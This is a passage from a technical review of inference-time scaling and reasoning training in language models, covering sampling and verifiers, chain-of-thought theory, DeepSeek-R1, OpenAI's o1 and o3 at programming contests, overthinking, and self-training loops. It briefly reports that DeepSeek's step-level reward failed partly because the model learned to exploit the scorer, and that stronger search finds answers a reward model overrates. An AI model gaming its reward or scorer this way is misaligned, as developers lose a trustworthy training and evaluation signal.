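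Snell and colleagues also trained a model to revise its own answers. Revising one answer many times worked best on easy problems, where the first attempt is usually close. Harder problems needed a mix of revisions and new attempts. When the model revised a correct answer, it made it wrong about 38 percent of the time, so the system needed a vote or a verifier to choose among the versions.

Choosing the method by problem difficulty matched or nearly matched best-of-n with as few as a quarter of the samples, for example 16 instead of 64. The researchers acknowledge that this count excludes the 2,048 samples per problem they used to estimate difficulty. A practical system would need to estimate it with much less compute.

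They then asked whether a small model with more inference could replace one with about 14 times as many weights. A larger model costs more both to train and to run, so the small model's allowance depends on how much use it gets. If $M$ is the ratio of sizes and $R$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) generated in use divided by the number used in training, then for the same total computation the small model can spend

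$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

times its normal amount on each answer. With $M$ = 14, this is about 258 times at $R$ = 0.16, 63 times at $R$ = 0.79 and only 16 times at $R$ = 22.

On easy and medium problems, the small model generally beat the larger one, especially with light use. On the hardest problems, or with heavy use, the larger model was usually the better use of compute. This agrees with Jones's Hex experiment, where adding search took less total compute than adding training for a few games, but more for millions. The comparison also favoured the small model a little. It had extra training in revision or a trained verifier, and it chose its strategy using difficulty levels taken from the answer key, while the larger model gave a single answer with no help. Even with these advantages, the small model still did worse on problems it almost never solved.

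### Letting the model check itself

Zhao and colleagues tried to pick out correct solutions without a separately trained verifier. Their system sampled 200 solutions to each problem from Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked the same model up to 50 times whether each one was correct. It returned the solution with the highest average score, settling near-ties by having the model compare the leading solutions in pairs. The table gives the number of problems solved on four sets, with OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model, for comparison.

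| Method | AIME 2024 (15 problems) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote among 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Self-checked choice from 200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one answer | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

The three Gemini rows use the same weights, and the system had no answer key, so the whole improvement comes from inference. On the problem where 124 solutions reached the same wrong answer, the checks gave the only correct solution a score of 0.98 and the wrong answer 0.36.

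The narrow win over o1-preview is less certain. Each figure comes from a single run, and on the AIME the difference is one problem. When Zhao and colleagues ran o1-preview themselves, it scored lower than the published result on the AIME (26 percent instead of 44) but higher on LiveBench Reasoning (77 percent instead of 67), which would put it above Gemini's 69 percent. Gemini's method also took a lot of computation, with as many as 10,000 checks on a single problem.

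Zhao and colleagues found that, on problems where at least one solution was correct, the system chose correctly more often as the number of solutions grew, even though there were more wrong ones to reject. They explain that a larger sample is more likely to include a clearly written correct solution, which is easier to recognise. Cobbe and colleagues' accuracy had fallen at large samples, but their small trained verifier gave each solution a fixed score, while Gemini reasoned about each solution afresh many times, and combining its verdicts averaged out some of the noise. Zhao and colleagues also stopped at 200 solutions, fewer than the number at which Cobbe and colleagues' accuracy began to fall.

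Gemini checked solutions poorly without guidance. It did better when it first rewrote a loose chain of reasoning as a formal proof, and when it could compare solutions, because a disagreement between them shows where an error may lie.

### Selection becomes the bottleneck

By 2026, open models were good enough that a single attempt often succeeded, which left less for sampling to add. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 answers from each of 20 model configurations on 120 recent contest problems. Median coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 56.5 percent with one answer to 82.1 percent with all 80. Selecting the correct answers proved difficult. The configuration with the best single answers, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, solved 75.6 percent of the problems in one attempt and had a coverage of 91.7 percent with 80, but a vote among those 80 answers solved only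 78.3 percent, achieving less than a fifth of the possible gain.

On 186 other contest problems, they used the newer Qwen3.6 as a judge that read each solution without seeing the right answer:

| Model writing the solutions | Coverage with 80 samples | Accuracy of the judge's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 94.6% | 86.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% |
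| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.6% | 81.7% |

On 8 to 16 percent of the problems, then, the samples included a right answer but the judge didn't pick it. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong solution, the judge scored the right one higher 88 percent of the time when the solutions came from gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, but only 74 percent of the time when they came from Qwen3.6 itself. A model may be less able to spot the kinds of mistake it makes. The effort setting controls how long gpt-oss reasons, and raising it from low to medium let the model solve many problems that it had missed in 80 shorter attempts.

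High coverage can also overstate a model's ability. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, gpt-oss at high effort averaged 45 percent per attempt and reached 82 percent coverage with 80 attempts. A program that guessed at random among ten options would cover almost every question in 80 tries. The model never chose the right option on 650 of the 3,600 questions, so it must have kept choosing the same wrong options on those.

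Other recent work tries to predict how much sampling will help before doing it. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, found that the highest scores a reward model gives tend to follow the tail of a bell curve, so a modest sample can be used to predict the best score in a much larger one. For a bell curve, the expected best of 10 samples is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above. The spread of scores can therefore matter more than their average. Suppose continuations of one partial solution average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those of another average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The first is the better choice for a single attempt, but the second is better for 100 attempts, because its expected best score is 2.5 and the first's is 1.75.

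Their method tries several partial solutions, estimates the best score each could yield, and uses the remaining compute on the most promising one. With the same amount of compute, it consistently found higher-scoring answers than best-of-n. However, the scores come from the reward model, so a method that is better at finding high-scoring answers is also better at finding answers that the model overrates.

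## Long chains of reasoning, 2022–2026

The computation in a long chain of thought is sequential, so each line can build on earlier lines or correct them. When a model instead draws 80 separate answers to a problem, it can't use the results of one attempt in another.

Language models could reason step by step before anyone trained them to do so. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, in front of each question. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, solved 57 percent of the GSM8K math word problems this way, compared with 18 percent when the examples gave only the answers. The weights were the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from inference. Smaller models gained little or nothing, often because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

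### What written steps add

A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, so a model with 60 layers performs 60 sequential rounds of computation before it produces its next token. A longer question gives each layer more to process in parallel, but it doesn't add rounds. Each token the model writes adds another 60, because the model feeds that token back into the first layer. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer can depend on up to 60,000 sequential rounds.

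Some problems need to be worked through in sequence. One example is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a 300-digit number whose factors nobody knows, and repeat this 500 times. Nobody has found a way to get the result much faster than doing the squarings in order. A model with 60 layers would have to fit all 500 squarings into those layers to answer at once, but it can do them one at a time if it writes down each result.

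In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much reasoning steps add to what a transformer can compute. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that break up into a few rounds of parallel work. If standard conjectures in computer science hold, it cannot even track five cups through a long enough series of shuffles. Reasoning steps add only a little if their number grows with the logarithm of the question's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can track the cups, or do any other task that requires only reading the input once and updating a memory of fixed size. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of a practical computation.

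In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes $T$ steps can do any calculation that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as repeated squaring and combining shuffles, and found that writing the steps helped greatly.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The proofs still matter for the imitation ceiling. A model that has learned only to predict the next line of human reasoning could continue a calculation far beyond the point where a person would give up, if it gets nearly every line right.

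### Errors and repairs

Getting nearly every step right is hard over a long chain. If each step is correct 99 percent of the time and any error ruins the answer, a 100-step chain succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, and a 1,000-step chain succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

Now suppose that the model notices and repairs some of its errors. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step and a share $r$ of errors repaired, the chance that $n$ steps succeed is

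$$\bigl(1-\varepsilon(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

If the model repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate per step drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. A 100-step chain then succeeds about 90 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step chain 37 percent. Without checking, extra steps mostly add chances for error. Repairing nine errors in ten lets the same model use chains ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

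Checking can also introduce errors. If the model repairs nine errors in ten but breaks one correct step in a hundred, the 100-step chain succeeds only 33 percent of the time, slightly less often than with no checking. Snell and colleagues' revision model had this problem severely and often made correct answers wrong.

### Learning to reason from right answers

Human writing is a poor source for learning to check and backtrack, because people usually publish the finished solution and leave out failed attempts. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first large reasoning model. It learned to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning, but OpenAI published few details. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a full account of its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes two models. The simpler one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero,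 had no examples of reasoning to copy during reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek started from a model of 671 billion weights that had only learned to predict text. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, with the reasoning and the final result in separately marked parts. A program compared the result with the answer key or, for programming problems, ran the code on tests. The reward had one part for a correct result and an equal part for using the markers properly. It didn't score the reasoning. The training method then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

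$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose all 16 answers use the markers properly and four are correct. Then $A_i$ is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one is correct, its $A_i$ is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Within a successful chain, a pointless remark gets as much credit as the decisive idea, so useful habits stand out only over many questions.

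A small penalty discouraged the model from moving far from a reference copy of itself, much like the penalty that kept Jacob and colleagues' game programs close to human play. But DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 training steps, so the model could still drift far from human text if that earned more reward.

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent with one answer per problem. Taking a vote among 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. By then the model scored well above the average contestant, who is a strong high-school student. On the MATH problems, accuracy improved most at the hardest level, from about 55 to 90 percent.

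The answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward didn't favour length. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. The model hardly used "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it heavily after step 8,000. DeepSeek caused part of that last increase by doubling the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Both length and accuracy then jumped, presumably because the old limit had been cutting off chains before they reached an answer.

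Guo and colleagues chose this method because they expected a model trained to copy human reasoning to be "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". But R1-Zero did have human reasoning to start from, since its base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether such answers explained the result, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before o1. Its AIME score rose to 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary fine-tuned version. Researchers still dispute how much reinforcement learning adds to what a base model can already do.

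The size of the base model mattered too. In DeepSeek's early trials with other small models, the answers got longer but became repetitive, and accuracy on the AIME didn't improve. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with prompting.

R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for staying in one language when it trained the finished model, DeepSeek-R1. In a test on a smaller model, that reward slightly lowered coding scores. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, about the same as o1. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chatbot built on the same base, scored 39.2 percent.

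Sampling many answers doesn't easily make up for a lack of long reasoning. A vote among 64 answers raised the AIME score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main non-reasoning model at the time, only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. On 366 problems from other 2024 contests, R1 solved 61.8 percent and used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent with 711 tokens, and a vote among 16 of its answers barely helped, although together they used more tokens than R1. The two models differ in more than the length of their answers, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of length alone. R1 also divides its computation better, writing fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It did this without the trial runs that Snell and colleagues had used to judge difficulty.

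### o1 and o3 in programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) shows that o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rises with the computation used for reinforcement learning and also with the computation used to answer at inference time.

The paper mainly compares a search procedure that people designed with reasoning that a model learned. OpenAI trained o1 further on code to make o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for high-school students. The model competed under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem.

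OpenAI built a more elaborate version of AlphaCode's method around the model. The system split each problem into the parts that the contest scores separately and sampled 10,000 programs from the model for each part. The model also wrote generators for random test inputs and checkers to reject invalid ones. The system grouped programs that gave the same outputs and ranked the groups using a learned score and the test results. It then submitted the best programs, starting with the hardest parts. OpenAI tuned the ranking by simulating earlier contests.

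Its successor, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and had no such machinery. OpenAI ran it on the same six problems after the contest and rated all the models on past contests from Codeforces, a programming site whose ratings resemble Elo.

| System | Choice of submissions | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 808 | – |
| o1 | none | 1,673 | – |
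| o1-ioi | none (at the IOI, 50 at random) | 1,807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | programs that pass the public tests | 2,092 | – |
| o1-ioi | full hand-designed strategy | 2,214 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | up to 10,000 submissions per problem | – | 362 |
| o3 | none (at the IOI, the 50 with the most computation) | 2,724 | 396 |

The o1-ioi rows share the same weights, so the differences between them come from selection at inference. Selection added about 400 points on Codeforces and raised the IOI score from 156 to 213. The model could have scored 362 at the IOI if it had been allowed to submit thousands of programs per problem, so the elaborate selection strategy achieved little more than a quarter of the gain possible with perfect selection. A gold medal required about 360 points, and o3 passed that mark with 50 submissions.

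The result supports a slightly weaker claim than OpenAI's conclusion that large-scale reinforcement learning alone is enough, without hand-made strategies. o3 did without the grouping and ranking, but it still drew 1,024 programs for each problem, and the judge counted the best result on each part across its 50 submissions. The IOI test also used a later version of o3 than the Codeforces test, with newer training data. o3 had more training than o1-ioi, so its lead over that model can't count as a gain from inference on fixed weights.

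o3's Codeforces rating was above those of 99.8 percent of competitors, which places it well within expert level. OpenAI claims that its models "nearly match the best humans".

### Whether reasoning replaces search

Some of the discarded methods reappeared in o3's chains of thought. o3 can run code while it reasons. When a fast program was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slower program that tried every possibility and was easy to get right. It then ran both on small random inputs and compared their outputs. OpenAI's engineers had designed a similar check for o1-ioi, but o3 learned this one through training on results.

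A long chain of reasoning contains search in the sense that the model proposes an approach, tests it, and returns to an earlier point if it fails. Schultz and colleagues had trained their chess model to write out search trees in a fixed format, but R1-Zero and o3 developed a looser form of search without being given a format.

Search within a chain of reasoning lacks several features of AlphaGo's tree search. A tree search can return to an earlier position exactly as it was, but an abandoned attempt in a chain stays in the text and influences what comes next. A tree search also counts how often it has tried each move, and its selection rule eventually forces it to try neglected ones. A reasoning model has no such rule, so it can keep returning to one bad idea until it reaches its length limit.

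Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tried the AlphaGo approach and gave it up. They had the model mark the steps in its solutions, ran a Monte Carlo tree search over those steps guided by a value network, and trained the model and the value network on the solutions found. There were vastly more possible continuations than in chess. When they limited the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions, and they couldn't train a value network good enough to improve the model round after round. Rewarding individual steps also failed, partly because the model learned to exploit the scorer. They still report that tree search can improve answers at inference when it uses a value network trained beforehand, but they couldn't reproduce AlphaGo Zero's cycle of learning from its own search.

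Reasoning models still benefit from external search. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME problems with one answer and 86.7 percent by a vote among 64 answers. At least one of the 64 was correct on 90.0 percent of the problems. Some chains evidently get stuck in a wrong approach that others avoid. As of September 2026, some systems for programming contests also used more than plain reasoning. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on executable code, along with GenCorrect, a procedure that repeatedly refines their programs at inference. Learned reasoning has replaced a good deal of hand-designed selection, but the best results still tend to come from combining it with sampling or another outside procedure.

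### Lengthening and cutting the chain

To measure the effect of a reasoning chain's length, researchers have to change the length without changing the model's weights. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simple method called *budget forcing*. A reasoning model writes a special marker when it has finished thinking. To shorten the chain, the system inserts that marker early, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. To lengthen the chain, the system blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", after which the model usually rechecks its work. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then reread the word after the added "Wait" and found three.

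The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. This took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The examples were meant to teach the model how to reason at length, so the researchers accepted that only about 54 percent of the solutions were correct. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, and budget forcing then raised it to 56.7 percent. The contest has 30 problems, so the training added seven solved problems and the extra thinking added two.

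Blocking the marker twice and adding "Wait" both times raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 53.3 percent, while adding "Hmm" or "Alternatively" instead left it unchanged. Blocking the marker without adding anything lowered the MATH score from 93.0 to 90.2 percent.

The gains stopped after about six repetitions, when the model tended to fall into loops. The length of text the model can handle sets another limit. When Muennighoff and colleagues asked for up to 512 steps of reasoning, the model reached that limit on 12 of the 30 problems and accuracy dropped sharply. They raised accuracy further by drawing 16 solutions in parallel and guiding them with a model that scored each step.

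Shortening the chain gives a better idea of how much depends on length. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used budget forcing to set the amount of reasoning for two models: Muennighoff and colleagues' s1-32B, and DeepSeek-R1-32B, a model smaller than R1 and trained on its answers. The table gives the two models' accuracy on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

| Tokens of reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
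|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

With the same weights, accuracy roughly doubled between 500 and 12,000 tokens. At 500 tokens, both models did about as well as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had done on the 2024 problems before any reasoning training. So most of what the training achieved seems to depend on the model having room to write. (Cutting a model off in mid-thought also handicaps it in a way its training never prepared it for, so the low scores may exaggerate this.)

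### When longer reasoning stops helping

In Zhou and colleagues' results, the gains shrink steadily and turn slightly negative after 12,000 tokens, a decline the researchers call *overthinking*. DeepSeek-R1-32B, for example, had reached the correct answer to one problem, 220, after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, its output included a double-check that raised a possible overcount, and the answer had changed to 198. Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which a correct answer became wrong, and in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer.

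A simple model of reconsideration accounts for this pattern. Suppose that each time the model goes back over a problem, it corrects a wrong answer with probability $g$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$. After many rounds, accuracy settles at

$$\frac{g}{g+b}$$

With $g$ at 10 percent and $b$ at 2 percent, this is 83 percent. A model that starts at 50 percent climbs towards that level and then stops improving, while one that starts at 95 percent gets worse. More thinking should therefore start to hurt sooner on easy problems, where the first answer is usually right. Zhou and colleagues report this pattern for the MATH problems, where the best length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

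The decline after 12,000 tokens is much less certain than the levelling off, which Muennighoff and colleagues also found independently. One AIME problem is worth 1.7 percentage points, so DeepSeek-R1-32B's loss of 0.9 points is about half a problem and s1-32B's loss is about one problem. Some of the paper's figures also conflict with its own test setup. The models gave one fixed answer per problem at each length, so with 60 problems a score of 55.8 percent isn't possible (33 right is 55.0 percent and 34 is 56.7). The paper's count of changed answers includes 94 changes from 16,000 tokens onward, although 16,000 was the longest chain tested.

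Forcing a model to continue might itself cause the errors, so Zhou and colleagues also looked at 312 chains that DeepSeek-R1-32B had extended beyond 8,000 tokens on its own. Accuracy fell with length there as well. But the model writes more on hard problems, so its long chains would be less accurate even if length did no harm. Muennighoff and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of length and difficulty by sampling repeated answers to the same problems and keeping only those below a set length. Accuracy was higher with tighter limits. They suspect that in short chains the model often took the right approach from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and attempts to recover from them, which would make length more a result of mistakes than a cause of them.

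At the IOI, by contrast, OpenAI submitted the o3 programs that had taken the most computation to produce, and these did well. One possible reason is that o3 could use the longer reasoning to run tests, which gave it new information, while s1-32B could only reread its own text.

Longer reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found almost no such effect on existing benchmarks, so they built five tasks to provoke it. One type of task adds irrelevant details to a trivial question, such as how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has. The researchers counted a decline only if accuracy fell by more than 2 percentage points and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. In their tests, longer reasoning mostly did no harm on older tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones, so longer reasoning and larger size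 seem to fail in different ways. Because the researchers designed the five tasks to produce failures, the results show that longer reasoning can hurt accuracy but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

Questions of fact are a more common weakness. A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but not the birthplace of an obscure painter if its weights don't hold it. Consistent with this, DeepSeek's R1 doubled DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the AIME, but on SimpleQA, a quiz about little-known facts, it scored 30.1 percent to V3's 24.9. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports the same weakness in 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, in tests that ran until March 2026.

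This is also the closest evidence on whether the leading models of 2026 overthink, but it doesn't settle the question. The newest model named dates from 2025, and the settings limited Gemini to 2,048 tokens of thinking and Claude to 4,096, far below the lengths at which Zhou and colleagues saw a decline. They tested only open models and warn that proprietary ones may behave differently. For contest mathematics, shrinking returns are well documented in open models, but there is no comparably good evidence that the strongest current models lose accuracy.

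## Training language models on their own best reasoning, 2022–2026

A language model that solves a problem on its hundredth attempt, or after 20,000 tokens of reasoning, has to do the same work again next time, because its weights haven't changed. Since 2022 researchers have collected such successes and trained the model on them to make it more likely to succeed on the first attempt. The method is a form of expert iteration, the loop behind AlphaGo Zero, with repeated sampling in place of tree search and an answer key in place of the rules of Go. In Go the loop took a program from random play to well past the best humans. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a language model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it already had.

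### The STaR loop

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and a large set of questions that came with answers but no worked solutions. The model read about ten worked examples, then wrote its reasoning and an answer for each question. A program compared the answers with the key and discarded the reasoning that led to wrong ones. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rest, and the improved model wrote the reasoning for the next round. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting, so only the training data carried over.

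A question that the model gets wrong provides no training data for this loop, so progress ends when the model stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model a second try at each failed question with the correct answer as a hint, because justifying a known answer is often easier than finding it. They then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had reached the answer unaided.

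On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J answered 36.6 percent correctly when prompted to reason and 60.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. The loop raised this to 68.8 percent without hints and 72.5 percent with them. GPT-3, about 30 times larger, reached 73.0 percent after fine-tuning on the answers, and people score 89 percent. The loop raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems only from 3.1 to 10.7 percent. GPT-J solved so few of these that the final model had trained on under 30 percent of the set. The smaller GPT-2 couldn't start the loop even on simple sums.

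Checking only the final answer lets incorrect reasoning through the filter. On questions with five options, a model that knows 30 percent of the answers and guesses the rest will get 44 percent right, and about a third of the reasoning that passes the filter will come from guesses. When Zelikman and colleagues tried more random sampling in place of hints, the model reached more correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and training on that reasoning made the model perform worse.

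### From filtering to reinforcement learning

STaR looks like imitation, since the model learns to predict text, but it approximates reinforcement learning. Let $x_i$ be a question, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ the reasoning and answer that the model writes. To raise the expected number of correct answers $J$, one adjusts the weights in the direction

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

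The factor $\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rest of the formula is the usual adjustment that makes a piece of text more likely. Multiplying that adjustment by zero has the same effect as discarding the attempt, so filtering and then fine-tuning adjusts the model in the same direction, apart from some shortcuts. For example, STaR takes only the model's preferred answer to each question and trains on the same batch many times.

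ReST-EM, which Avi Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023 in *Beyond Human Data*, samples many solutions to each problem, which brings harder problems into the training set. A problem that the model solves 5 percent of the time has an 81 percent chance of contributing at least one solution if the model tries 32 times. The researchers also capped the number of solutions kept per problem so that easy ones wouldn't dominate. Their models did better after training on these solutions than on solutions written by people, though the gains faded after a few rounds.

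The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero repeats the same steps in smaller, more frequent rounds, and also makes wrong attempts less likely instead of ignoring them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a single loop of data generation and training. It is usually called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* because a program can check each answer. In all these methods, the answer key can be used to identify a better answer but, unlike AlphaGo Zero's tree search, doesn't help the model find one.

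### What distillation can compress

Once a system can produce good reasoning, a model can learn from it in two ways. It can learn to give the answer without the reasoning, which reduces computation at inference time, or to write out the reasoning, which usually increases the computation needed for each answer.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta tried to train a model to answer without writing out its reasoning. They had a Llama 2 chat model answer questions with the help of intermediate text, kept the answers that stayed consistent across repeated samples, and trained the model to give those answers directly. This worked for several methods, including one in which the model restates a question in its own words before answering. Distilling that method raised the model's accuracy at joining the last letters of a list of words from 30 to 98 percent,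 with no written steps. The approach failed with chain-of-thought reasoning on GSM8K.

Much of the difference probably comes from how many steps depend on one another. A model can look up the last letters of several words in parallel, while a word problem may need the result of one calculation before the next can begin. Training can make each step more reliable or teach the model to combine steps, but it can't fit an arbitrarily long sequential calculation into a fixed number of layers. AlphaGo Zero's network also remained weaker on its own than when combined with search.

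DeepSeek took the other route and used R1 to teach smaller models to reason at length. It fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1-style solutions, without any reinforcement learning on the small models themselves. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights then scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek also put the same base model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it reached only 47.0 percent. (The comparison leaves out the cost of training the far larger teacher.)

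Distillation put the method of reasoning into these smaller models' weights, but they still have to reason through each new problem at inference time. That is why the 32-billion-weight model lost so much accuracy when Zhou and colleagues cut its reasoning short.

### Making rare successes common

A model may fail at a problem because it can never solve it or because it solves it only once in a hundred attempts. Reinforcement learning could help in either case, and the improvement would look the same in a score based on one attempt per problem. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, can help distinguish the two cases.

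Suppose that a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. After training, the model has a 90 percent chance per attempt on 70 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5 percent of the set and the trained model 63 percent. With a hundred attempts, the base model solves 99 percent of the problems at least once and the trained model 70 percent. The base model overtakes the trained model at 24 attempts. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve 30 percent of the problems that the base model could.

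The better choice of model also depends on the checker. Suppose a system keeps sampling until the checker accepts an answer. If the checker passes 1 percent of wrong answers, the base model gets about 84 percent of the problems right and the trained model 70 percent. If the checker passes 10 percent, the base model drops to 34 percent and the trained model to 69 percent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported a crossing of this kind in mathematics, programming and problems that combine images with text. On the Minerva mathematics problems, for example, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and measured its accuracy at several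 points:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New Omni-MATH problems, 1 attempt | New Omni-MATH problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy with one attempt nearly tripled on the new problems, while coverage fell by 5 points. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A similarly trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach but doesn't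 teach them new ways of reasoning.

The evidence that coverage shrinks is weaker than the evidence that it fails to grow. Most of the drop in the table comes after step 150. After that step, accuracy with one attempt rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on new ones, so the model was probably overfitting to the small training set. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. At 256 attempts, three of the six had higher coverage than the base model on the new Omni-MATH problems, and all six did on the MATH problems. This contradicts their summary that base models consistently have higher coverage, although the differences are small.

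More recent work has reproduced the main pattern. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solved 19.8 percent and the base model 10.3 percent. The trained model still led by 8 to 10 points at 64 attempts, but at 256 the two were nearly level, at 61.4 percent for the trained model and 61.6 percent for the base model.

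The models' answers had also become more alike. Among 16 solutions to the same problem, the base model produced nearly 16 different openings on average. The trained model produced about 3, and its solutions usually began "Alright, I have this problem". Cobbe and colleagues' overtrained generator had lost variety in the same way. Reduced variety may not fully explain the trained models' lower coverage. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as random as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

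### Guesses and useful choices

One objection to these findings is that a correct final answer may be a guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program picking numbers at random would have a 23 percent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 tries and a 64 percent chance in 1,024. A base model's answers are more varied, so it makes more distinct guesses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites work that judges the reasoning as well as the answer and reaches more favourable conclusions about reinforcement learning.

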